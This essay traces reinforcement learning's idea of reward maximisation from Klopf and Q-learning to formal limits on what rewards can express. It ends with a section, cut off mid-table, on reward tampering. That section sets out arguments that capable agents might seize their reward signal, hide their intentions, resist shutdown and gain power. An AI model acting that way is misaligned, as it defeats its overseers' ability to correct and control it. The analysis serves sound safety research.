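Klopf noticed that a neuron could raise its total trivially, by setting its inhibitory weights to zero and its excitatory weights to their maximum. He ruled this out because it could not provide a basis for learning or survival. That explains why evolution would select against such neurons, but not why a neuron that maximised only its total would not set its weights this way.

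Klopf used "seek" to mean only that feedback moves a system towards a particular state, but calling neurons hedonists suggests a motive. He also inferred that animals are hedonists because the neurons that control them are. This does not follow. For example, firms that each try to maximise their own profit can compete until their combined profit falls. Klopf partly allowed for this by proposing that the brain maximises excitation only for a controlling region in the midbrain and thalamus.

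### From pole balancing to Q-learning

Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine his hypothesis. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1970s, and Sutton followed as a graduate student. Barto recalls in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, that the hypothesis was "kind of a crazy idea", since researchers then treated neurons as logic gates.

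Sutton and Barto found that many researchers who thought they were studying trial and error were studying error correction. In error correction, a teacher supplies the right answer and the system reduces the difference between that answer and its own. A reward only evaluates what the system did, and whoever gives it doesn't need to know the right action.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. One part of the program, the *actor*, chose the movements, while another, the *critic*, learned to predict the penalty. Whenever the critic's prediction became more favourable, the program immediately reinforced the actor's recent movements. The same method works for the rat half-way to the cup, because reaching that point predicts food and so can reinforce the steps that led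 there.

The program worked, but it had little connection to existing theory. Watkins, in *Turing Award 2025*, recalls reading the paper repeatedly on a flight home from California in 1987. In his employer's library, he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Its methods required whoever did the calculation to know the whole Markov decision process. Watkins asked what an animal could learn if it lived inside such a process and experienced it one state at a time.

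Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from behavioural ecology, where biologists can use dynamic programming to calculate an animal's best policy. Watkins thought it implausible that animals do these calculations themselves, and looked for simpler ways they could learn the same values from experience. One result was Q-learning. The thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning's estimates would approach the optimal values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992.

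Klopf's claim now had a precise counterpart in which the quantity to maximise was the expected return. At least one trial-and-error rule had been proved to find the policy with the highest expected return if it tried every action often enough. Barto, Sutton and Watkins presented the combined approach to other researchers in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, which treated tasks with delayed consequences as sequential decision problems. The proof supports the claim about learning for a learner that can store a separate value for every state and action. It has no bearing on what motivates the learner, although the phrase "maximises reward" can express both the theorem and Klopf's hedonism.

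Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program showed that the combination could work at a larger scale. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, and Barto estimated that computers of the time would have needed over 1,000 years to update each position once by conventional dynamic programming. Tesauro's program learned from roughly a million games against itself and played near the level of the best humans. However, it only approximated the best policy, and the proof for Q-learning did not cover its neural network.

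In later slides, Watkins also asks whether it is plausible that animals have a reward function at all. He mentions *instinctual drift*, in which trained animals slip back into instinctive behaviour even when this delays their food or makes them lose it, and asks whether such cases are exceptions or something fundamental.

### The dopamine finding

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the brain uses a signal much like the *prediction error* in temporal-difference learning. This error is the reward just received plus the current prediction of future reward, minus the previous prediction. Schultz's laboratory had recorded the activity of neurons that release dopamine in monkeys while the animals received juice.

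Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times, that juice worth 1 follows it, and that there is no discounting. The errors are then:

| Stage | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | 1 | −1 |

The recordings showed the same pattern. At first the neurons fired in a burst when unexpected juice arrived. After learning, they responded to the signal that predicted the juice instead. If the juice then failed to come, their activity dipped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

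This is impressive evidence for the theory, because researchers had developed the algorithms before they knew of these data. But it concerns how the brain learns to predict reward, and cannot show that animals choose actions to maximise it. The errors in the table would be the same for an animal that had no choice to make and only watched the light and drank the juice. Barto adds that the finding does not directly support Klopf's hypothesis about individual neurons either.

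### Purpose as correcting an error

Another tradition explained goals without assuming that anything is maximised. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition.

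Rosenblueth and colleagues emphasised *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. If the correction is too strong, the system overshoots by more each time. They compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

The paper helped found *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Later cyberneticians such as Ross Ashby applied similar ideas to *homeostasis*, keeping conditions such as body temperature within the limits an animal needs to survive, and modern theories of regulation build on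 this work.

Klopf knew this work and rejected it as an account of an animal's primary goal. He argued that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for reaching a maximum, which would explain why animals devote so much effort to it. If so, a maximiser could often look like a regulator, but this does not show that animals are maximisers. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Barto describes Klopf's objection as being that intelligence is "about maximizing, it's about improving", whereas homeostasis keeps things the same.

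Maximising has an advantage over error correction when nobody knows the right target. A rat in an unfamiliar maze cannot calculate how far its meal falls short of the best possible one, but it can learn which of two paths leads to more food. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) described reinforcement learning as a direct approach to adaptive optimal control, and distinguished optimisation from *tracking*, which means keeping a system close to a set course. A temporal-difference learner still corrects errors in its predictions, but it uses those predictions to look for the highest return.

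### Economic man and radical behaviourism

Some critics count these origins against the theory. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. In a response titled *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov argues that this proposal comes from *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who rationally pursues wealth, and largely repeats radical behaviourism, Skinner's programme of explaining behaviour by its history of reinforcement.

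The idea of reward maximisation came only partly from economics. Reinforcement learning shares the mathematics of expected utility with economics, but Klopf appealed to Aristotle and Watkins began with animal behaviour. Economists also borrowed from research on learning. In 1973 John Cross applied Bush and Mosteller's learning rules to standard economic models, and one aim of the research that followed was to build simulated agents that resembled real people more closely than the idealised maximiser did.

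Glukhov's main economic examples are entrepreneurs, who typically earn little from their innovations, and criminals, who could often earn more legally. These examples are evidence against the claim that people maximise wealth, but a reward can include things other than money. Glukhov replies that once we add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment, we can no longer say what the person is maximising. This objection is fair when theorists choose the reward after seeing the behaviour, but it is weaker for an engineered system, whose designers write down the reward beforehand.

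The link with behaviourism is stronger, since Klopf took his mechanism directly from Skinner. Silver and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning allows an agent to construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but gave them a secondary role. This weakens the reply, but internal states have a larger role in reinforcement learning. An agent's learned predictions of future reward help to determine its next action, and a model-based agent also plans ahead. These parts of the theory come more from Samuel and Bellman than from Skinner.

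A behaviourist method does not by itself lead to reward maximisation either. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their approach "behavioristic" because it examined an object's inputs and outputs but not its internal organisation. They defined purpose using a target and an error, without a quantity to maximise.

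## The view that every goal can be written as a reward to maximise

In 2004 Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that everything "we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The hypothesis is about how goals can be specified, so it could be true even if no algorithm ever found the best policy and no agent ever cared about reward.

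The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains that if McCarthy was right, and every goal can be written as a reward, then anyone who builds a good enough reward maximiser has built artificial intelligence.

### The case for a single number

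An agent has to make trade-offs when it acts, even if nobody writes them down. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. When it reaches a foggy road with a passenger who is late for a flight, any speed it picks implies a rate of exchange between safety and time. If these rates are consistent, a single numerical reward can express them, and the designer can then inspect and correct them.

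Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough* that people can supply the reward through ratings or a thumbs-up instead of a formula, so it can express a goal as vague as "I'll know it when I see it". For designers who want a formula, Shi and Knox (2026) describe a method in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The designer starts with a task described in ordinary language, works out its basic objectives and how to measure them, and then weights each measure by asking people about their preferences.

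Silver and colleagues distinguish the reward hypothesis from their bolder suggestion that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately, because the squirrel would go hungry without them.

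On this view, even a trivial reward could produce sophisticated behaviour. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help or set up a company.

Proponents' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that earned 1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them together, found new opening sequences and played safe when it was ahead. The same method produced a different set of skills in chess.

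An agent that earns high reward in an environment must have the abilities that high reward there requires. It is less certain that a real learner could acquire those abilities by trial and error. Silver and colleagues conjecture that it could, but give no guarantee about how much experience it would need. AlphaZero could play huge numbers of complete games, each with a clear result. But an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, if it knew nothing about business, would take a very long time to earn its first reward from founding a company.

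### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between *histories* (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time on, the histories it tends to produce are always preferred to the other's. They prove that a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the preference meets five conditions, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility.

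*Completeness* requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to find them equally good. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which someone might be unable to compare. Being unable to compare them differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose the walk if it came with a small gift, while someone who can't compare the two may still have no answer.

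Preferences must also not go round in a circle, a condition called *transitivity*. Suppose the taxi's designer prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks the routes like this:

| Route | Safety | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| City streets | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Ring road | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

The motorway beats the city streets on safety and time, the city streets beat the ring road on time and energy, and the ring road beats the motorway on safety and energy. No assignment of one number to each route can reproduce these comparisons, because each route's number would have to be larger than the next one's, and the last larger than the first.

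*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. Goals with limits on averages can break this condition. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximise profit, provided that its taxis are not late on average. Trip A earns £20 and arrives on time, trip B earns £40 and arrives ten minutes late, and trip C earns nothing and arrives ten minutes early. The firm prefers A to B because B is late. But if a coin toss decides between each of them and C, the mixture with B is on time and earns £20 on average, while the mixture with A earns only £10, so the firm prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues use an example like this to show that constrained Markov decision processes can violate the conditions of their theorem.

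A rule that puts safety absolutely first violates *continuity*. Suppose a manager prefers a profit of £2 to a profit of £1, and either to a serious injury. Continuity requires that, at some probability of injury, the manager is indifferent between a certain £1 and a gamble that yields either £2 or the injury. A manager who refuses any risk of injury, however small, is never indifferent between the two. Hardly anyone follows this rule consistently, since people accept a small risk of injury when they cross a road to buy a slightly better sandwich.

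The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, is that putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them but must not reverse it. The difference is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step. Someone who wants pasta for dinner after a curry lunch, and curry after a pasta lunch, breaks this condition. Let $d$ be the value of curry on its own minus the value of pasta on its own. To match these preferences, the difference after a curry lunch, $\gamma(\text{curry})\,d$, must be negative, and the difference after a pasta lunch, $\gamma(\text{pasta})\,d$, must be positive. Since neither factor can be negative, no value of $d$ satisfies both requirements.

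If a preference meets all five conditions, it has a utility $u$ that builds up one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front of it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step and $\gamma(t)$ is its discount. The better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues have also written out the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

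The equation lets us recover the reward from the preference. If the utility of an empty history is set at zero, the reward for a step is the utility of that step alone. Taking the same step twice is worth $r + \gamma r$, so if one step is worth 2 and two are worth 3.8, the step's discount must be $3.8/2 - 1 = 0.9$. To find the utility of each history, we ask which gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good. Because the discount may vary from step to step, the theorem allows more goals than the usual theory, which has a single discount factor.

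Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people often violate utility theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This reply is fair when a driver misjudges a probability. It is less convincing when somebody thinks carefully and still finds two values impossible to compare, because then the goal itself violates the theory.

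A preference that meets the first four conditions but not the fifth can still be a reward, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history. At each step the agent gets the change in utility that the step has caused, and these changes add up to the utility of the complete history:

$$[u(h_1) - u(h_0)] + [u(h_2) - u(h_1)] + \dots + [u(h_n) - u(h_{n-1})] = u(h_n) - u(h_0)$$

Sutton's statement does not require the reward to be Markov, so the reward can depend on past events. The person who likes a change at dinner is therefore not a counterexample, though the manager who refuses every risk of injury still is. But a reward that depends on the past needs a complete memory of it, which a real agent or observer may not have. Allowing such rewards also makes the hypothesis less informative, because the reward is then only the goal's own utility divided across time steps.

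### A goal that needs memory

No Markov reward could express an office manager's wish that a robot go round two waste stations in the same direction. A mirror image of this case shows the arithmetic behind the problem and a way to fix it. A security robot alternates between two gates for ever, whatever it does at them. At each gate it can check the lock (action A) or the camera (action B). Its manager wants it to check the lock at one gate and the camera at the other, but doesn't mind which gate gets which check.

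Write AB for the policy of choosing A at the first gate and B at the second. Its return from the first gate is

$$V(AB) = w_1\,r_1(A) + w_2\,r_2(B)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the discounted numbers of visits to the gates. These weights are the same for every policy, because the robot's actions do not affect where it goes. Each of the four possible rewards therefore appears once on either side of this equation:

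$$V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)$$

So, as with the waste stations, no Markov reward can put both mixed policies above both uniform ones. The table gives the returns at a discount factor of 0.5 for two attempts, and for a third reward that uses memory:

| Policy | 1 for the lock at the first gate and the camera at the second | 1 for every lock | With memory: 1 for a check that differs from the last |
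|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| BA | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| AA | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| BB | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Once the state includes the robot's last check, both of the manager's policies earn 1 and the other two earn nothing. Here the robot has to remember only one check. If the right action depended on the last 20, the robot would have to distinguish over a million combinations at each gate. The designer must also know in advance what the robot should remember.

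The reward in the first column makes one good policy optimal, and a defender of Markov rewards could say that this is all the manager needs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, agree that a Markov reward can make any single fixed policy optimal if that policy involves no chance. They argue that this test is too weak, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly. The table supports this, since in the first column a learner that just misses the best policy settles on AA, which the manager rejects, while the acceptable BA comes last.

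*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. It proves this for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and Ho later say the result holds for any finite environment, which is too broad. In an environment with a single state, choosing a policy just means choosing an action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

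The original paper also gives an algorithm for finding a reward when one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each policy visits each state. It then looks for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. If no such reward exists, the algorithm reports that. The calculation is efficient, but it needs a complete description of the environment.

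The researchers ran this algorithm on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and sets were less likely to have one when their acceptable policies were less alike. Tasks that no reward can express therefore occur beyond a few contrived cases. But people do not choose their goals at random from lists of policies, so the experiment can't show how often a practical goal would have no suitable reward.

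One of the paper's examples is less troubling for this view. Suppose a designer cares what a robot would do in a room it can never enter. Two policies that differ only in that room always receive the same reward, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that such policies produce identical histories, so any goal about outcomes should rank them equally.

### Caring about risk

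Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble brings 5.5 on average. Economists often describe such a person as maximising expected utility, where utility grows more slowly as the total rises, as the square root of the total does. With the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

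If the same person already has 100, they should take the gamble. A guaranteed total of 105 has a utility of 10.25, while an even chance of 100 or 111 has an expected utility of 10.27. The right choice depends on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward cannot depend on past earnings unless the state records them.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, then one return is a positive constant times the other, plus a constant. Such a rescaling leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged, so no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's.

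The proof compares every conceivable sequence, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. If only one route leads to each state, the state shows what came before it, so the designer can adjust the rewards as required. But this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the adjusted rewards would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

The obvious fix is to add the running total to the state and reward each increase in its square root. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose a general framework that applies a utility function to the return, so the designer can keep simple rewards and change the utility separately. However, returns then no longer add up from step to step, so the ordinary Bellman equation fails and the learner may have to keep a record of past rewards. A task with 1,000 states and 1,000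 possible totals has up to a million combinations to learn about.

Silver and colleagues state that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate, despite the apparent contradiction, because Silver and colleagues allow the environment that produces the reward to depend on everything that has happened so far.

Giving an agent memory does not make every attitude to risk expressible as a reward to maximise. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. It receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. If the penalty is three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent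 has to remember its first reward to get the higher score.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth condition and say that a richer state fixes it. Abel and colleagues, by contrast, say that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. The variance penalty also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 1 scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, so the agent turns down a chance of improvement that carries no risk of loss. Adding memory can make the right policy optimal in the example, but no reward reproduces the whole preference.

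One might dismiss the goal as irrational because it means turning down free improvements. The economist Maurice Allais found a case that is harder to dismiss, which Abel and colleagues cite. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both, so independence requires the same choice each time. Anyone who stands by both choices has a goal that no reward can express, even a reward with memory.

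### Several objectives

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, objects to turning several objectives into one number. The usual method is to multiply the score on each objective by a weight and add the results. Some sensible compromises then never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

Suppose a fast taxi scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for comfort, a gentle one scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. If punctuality has weight $w$ and comfort $1 - w$, their weighted totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either the fast or the gentle taxi always totals at least 5, so no value of $w$ ranks the balanced taxi first. Yet a passenger who judges a journey by its worse aspect would choose the balanced taxi.

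Skalse and Abate prove that if some Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as a rule for combining several returns, then a weighted sum of the original rewards gives that order too. Apart from trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of maximising the lowest return, putting one objective strictly first, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a set level. Shi and Knox's method produces a weighted sum, so it can recover the right weights only for preferences that a weighted sum can express.

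In the taxi example, tossing a coin to choose between the fast and the gentle taxi gives an average of 5 on both scores, which beats the balanced taxi on both. That would satisfy a company that looks at averages over many journeys, but not a passenger, since every journey would score 0 on one of the two. In their 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues distinguish the company's case, where utility is applied to the average scores, from the passenger's, where utility is applied to each journey's scores and the results are then averaged.

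A reward that keeps track of both scores can express the passenger's goal, because the passenger maximises an ordinary expected utility. No reward can express the company's rule, however much memory it uses, because the rule breaks independence. Under that rule, the fast and the gentle taxi are equally bad, each with a worst average of 0, but an even mixture of the two is better than either.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that evolution has given animals several objectives, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. This does not rule out a single reward. If the state includes hunger and thirst, a Markov reward can value food more when the animal is hungry.

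Their practical argument is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can change its behaviour quickly when priorities change, and can show people which trade-offs are available. They imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. If an agent with separate objectives had never weighed an animal's safety against production, it could detect its uncertainty and ask somebody or shut down. An agent that had seen only the total reward would have no information about how much each objective had contributed.

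Someone still has to supply a rule for trading off the separate scores before the agent can choose an action. If that rule meets the first four conditions, the result is a single number again. Much of this dispute is therefore about when to fix the trade-off and who should do it. With a scalar reward, engineers fix it before training. Vamplew and colleagues would often leave it to the system's users, who may be better placed to judge but would then have to make the decision themselves.

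### What an agent could have done

Some goals concern what an agent is able to do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. The agent must avoid places it couldn't return from, but it doesn't have to go back.

Suppose a cleaning robot must always be able to go back the way it came. It trains in a building where a fire door opens from both sides, then moves to one where the door locks behind it. Going through the door is acceptable in the first building and forbidden in the second, although the state and action may be the same. A reward that gives this step one number can't be right in both buildings. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each environment, but if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in all environments.

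A longer memory does not solve this problem. A robot that goes through the door and finishes its work without turning back has the same history in both buildings, but it has broken the instruction in only one. Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a goal, because it applies only to goals that are preferences between histories, without reference to the environment.

The designer could write a new reward for each building or include the locks in the state. Either way, someone must find out which steps are reversible, and Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. The robot could instead learn a model of the building and calculate the reward from it, but then any mistake in the model would also be a mistake about the goal.

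### Different signals for different parts

A reward may describe a goal accurately and still be a poor signal to learn from. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) imagines designing the brain of a songbird that learns by trial and error. To improve its singing, the bird should get more reward the better its song sounds. But it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food. The worse it sings, the more it needs to practise, so for that decision, practice should be more rewarding when the song sounds bad.

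Rewarding improvement does not work either, because a bird that improves slowly would find practice unrewarding just when it should persist. Byrnes describes an evolved solution in which different parts of the brain receive different signals. The part that controls the song gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides whether to practise gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

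In theory, a single reward could account for the bird's early practice. If the bird received a reward only for the quality of its adult song, early practice would have a high action value because it leads to better singing later. But the bird would have to learn this from a reward that arrived months afterwards, perhaps too late to be useful. The example is therefore evidence against relying on one signal for learning, but not against the claim that every goal can be written as a reward to maximise.

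Byrnes gives another reason not to train every part of a brain on reward, using the example of a man called Ned, whose whole brain changes after a bad event to make that event less likely. On a camping trip, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, as intended, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. To avoid such wishful thinking, the parts of the brain that form beliefs need to learn from whether their predictions come true.

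Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with several signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. Silver and colleagues say that an agent may learn from signals besides reward, and that its internal reward may differ from its designer's goal. With those allowances, "reward is enough" describes only the test that the whole system has to pass. Byrnes finds that claim trivial, because evolution has already produced intelligence by selecting for reproductive success. The claim also no longer implies that any part of the agent learns by maximising the designer's reward.

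### Reward as one language for goals

Abel and colleagues list the reward hypothesis as the third of three dogmas. The other two are the field's habits of modelling environments more carefully than agents and of treating learning as a search for a solution after which learning can stop. They want researchers to abandon those two, but say the reward hypothesis doesn't really deserve to be called a dogma. They advise researchers to remember that writing a Markov reward commits the designer to all five conditions, and to consider other ways of stating a goal.

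*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* offers a helpful picture in which Alice uses reward to convey a task she wants Bob, a learning agent, to do. In this picture the goal belongs to Alice, so a theorem about which goals she can convey has no bearing on whether Bob wants reward.

Alice could use other languages, such as temporal logic, which can express requirements like "visit the laboratory, then the charger, and never enter the kitchen". Abel and Ho compare such languages by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. They report that constraints and average reward can both express more than a Markov reward and still allow dynamic programming, while putting one objective strictly before another also expresses more but rules out dynamic programming.

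Abel and Ho suggest that researchers may have chosen the standard way of combining rewards because it makes values easy to calculate. Easy calculation is a good reason for an engineer to start with a Markov reward, but it isn't evidence that the goals people already have are sums of rewards.

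## The view that capable learners will come to pursue reward itself

Even if a designer writes a reward that expresses the goal exactly, the trained agent may want something else. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable learner will come to want the reward itself. They think it will work out that its reward comes from a physical process, such as a person entering a number on a computer, and will try to control that process. Changing the process instead of doing the task is called *reward tampering*. A rubbish robot would be tampering if it broke into the labelling computer and marked all its attempts as successes.

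### The task and the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, such as its rewards. If such an agent controls a rubbish-sorting robot, it can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the task hypothesis, reward comes from putting rubbish in the right tray. On the signal hypothesis, it comes from a 1 appearing in the labelling computer. Every past reward fits both hypotheses, because the labeller entered a 1 whenever the robot sorted correctly. The labeller meant the 1 as a message about the rubbish, but no observation can refute the idea that sending the message was itself the goal.

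The hypotheses imply different outcomes if a 1 appears while the rubbish is still unsorted, so the agent could test them by making this happen. Suppose it has 1,000 attempts left and earns 0.8 per attempt by sorting, and that controlling the signal would earn it 1 per attempt if the signal hypothesis is true. A test uses up one attempt, so the agent gives up about 0.8 in reward. Even if it gives the signal hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the expected gain is about $0.01 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.2 = 2$, so the test is worth doing. With 100 attempts left, the expected gain is only 0.2, which is less than the reward given up, so the test is not worth doing. If a test supports the signal hypothesis, the agent has reason to take control of the signal and to stop people from taking it back.

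In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the six premises behind this argument and considers how each could fail:

| Premise | How one could deny it |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person. | It may do well without asking where reward comes from. |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | It may avoid unfamiliar experiments, for example because training keeps it close to human behaviour. |
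| It has no large initial bias against the signal hypothesis. | In a narrow task, the task hypothesis may be much simpler. |
| Testing one hypothesis against the other costs little. | If the agent plans only a short way ahead, a test costs more than it could gain. |
| If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. | Physical containment might supply such an argument. |
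| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest for control, if winning is possible. | Agents may never become that capable. |

Cohen accepts that some of these premises fail for some agents. A program that has only seen chessboards can explain its reward with a simple theory in which the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. The rival theory is more complex because it includes a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. But Cohen expects most economically useful agents to need a model of the real world, and in such a model the signal hypothesis is no longer far-fetched.

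The premise about hypotheses is harder to defend, because Cohen takes it to mean that the agent will deliberately work out how to get reward. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. In its first attempts at each game, it has to find out what raises the score, and then use what it has found. Cohen argues that no agent could do this well without trying to get reward, and that an agent that found this strategy effective would try it elsewhere.

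The example shows that an agent may need reward as information. Someone playing an unfamiliar game watches the score to find out what the game is about, but may have no wish to edit the file that stores it. An agent could likewise understand exactly how to raise its reward and use this knowledge only to work out its task. Cohen's argument also requires the claim that the agent uses this knowledge to get reward.

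People seem to be a counterexample, since they learn from reward but mostly don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because evolution gave them other goals directly, such as sexual attraction. This reply is fair, but it narrows the argument, because language models are not pure reinforcement learners either. They learn to imitate a huge amount of human writing before they receive any reward.

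### The bear and the fish

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors illustrate the worry with an analogy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. Once the cub grows into a grizzly that knows its own strength, it can take the fish and no longer has a reason to do tricks.

In an AI system, the fish corresponds to a number in computer memory that the training procedure uses to adjust the agent. An agent that understood this would see that each of its past successes ended with a high number in that location. If it could write to that location, it could give itself the maximum reward at every step, whether or not it did what people asked.

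The operators would intervene if they noticed. An agent that wants the most total future reward therefore has reason to hide its intentions, prevent people from switching it off, and gain enough power to protect the computer. It could become dangerous this way without being hostile to people.

The paper describes tampering as the only correct way for the agent to generalise from its training. This is right if the agent already wants reward, as the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it. But the bear eats the fish, while the reward is a number in memory that only determines how training changes the network. The dispute is about whether these changes make the network want that number.

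An example in the same paper suggests that capable learners need not come to pursue reward itself. A game-playing agent received reward only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The reward was accurate for the task, but the agent had learned to pursue neither the coin nor the reward.

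### Two ways to judge a future with a different reward

Even an agent that does maximise reward need not tamper with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two objectives. A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. A *current-reward-function agent* predicts what will happen and judges it by the reward function it has now. At time $k$, their objectives are:

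$$\text{Standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\quad \text{Current-reward-function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $m$ is the last step, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$. The standard agent scores each future state by the function in force when it reaches that state, while the other agent scores them all by $\Theta_k$, the current function.

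Suppose a task gives an agent a reward of 5 per step for ten steps. The agent can also use one step to press a button, which gives no reward itself but changes the reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 100, whatever the agent does.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Value under the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task for ten steps | 50 | 50 |
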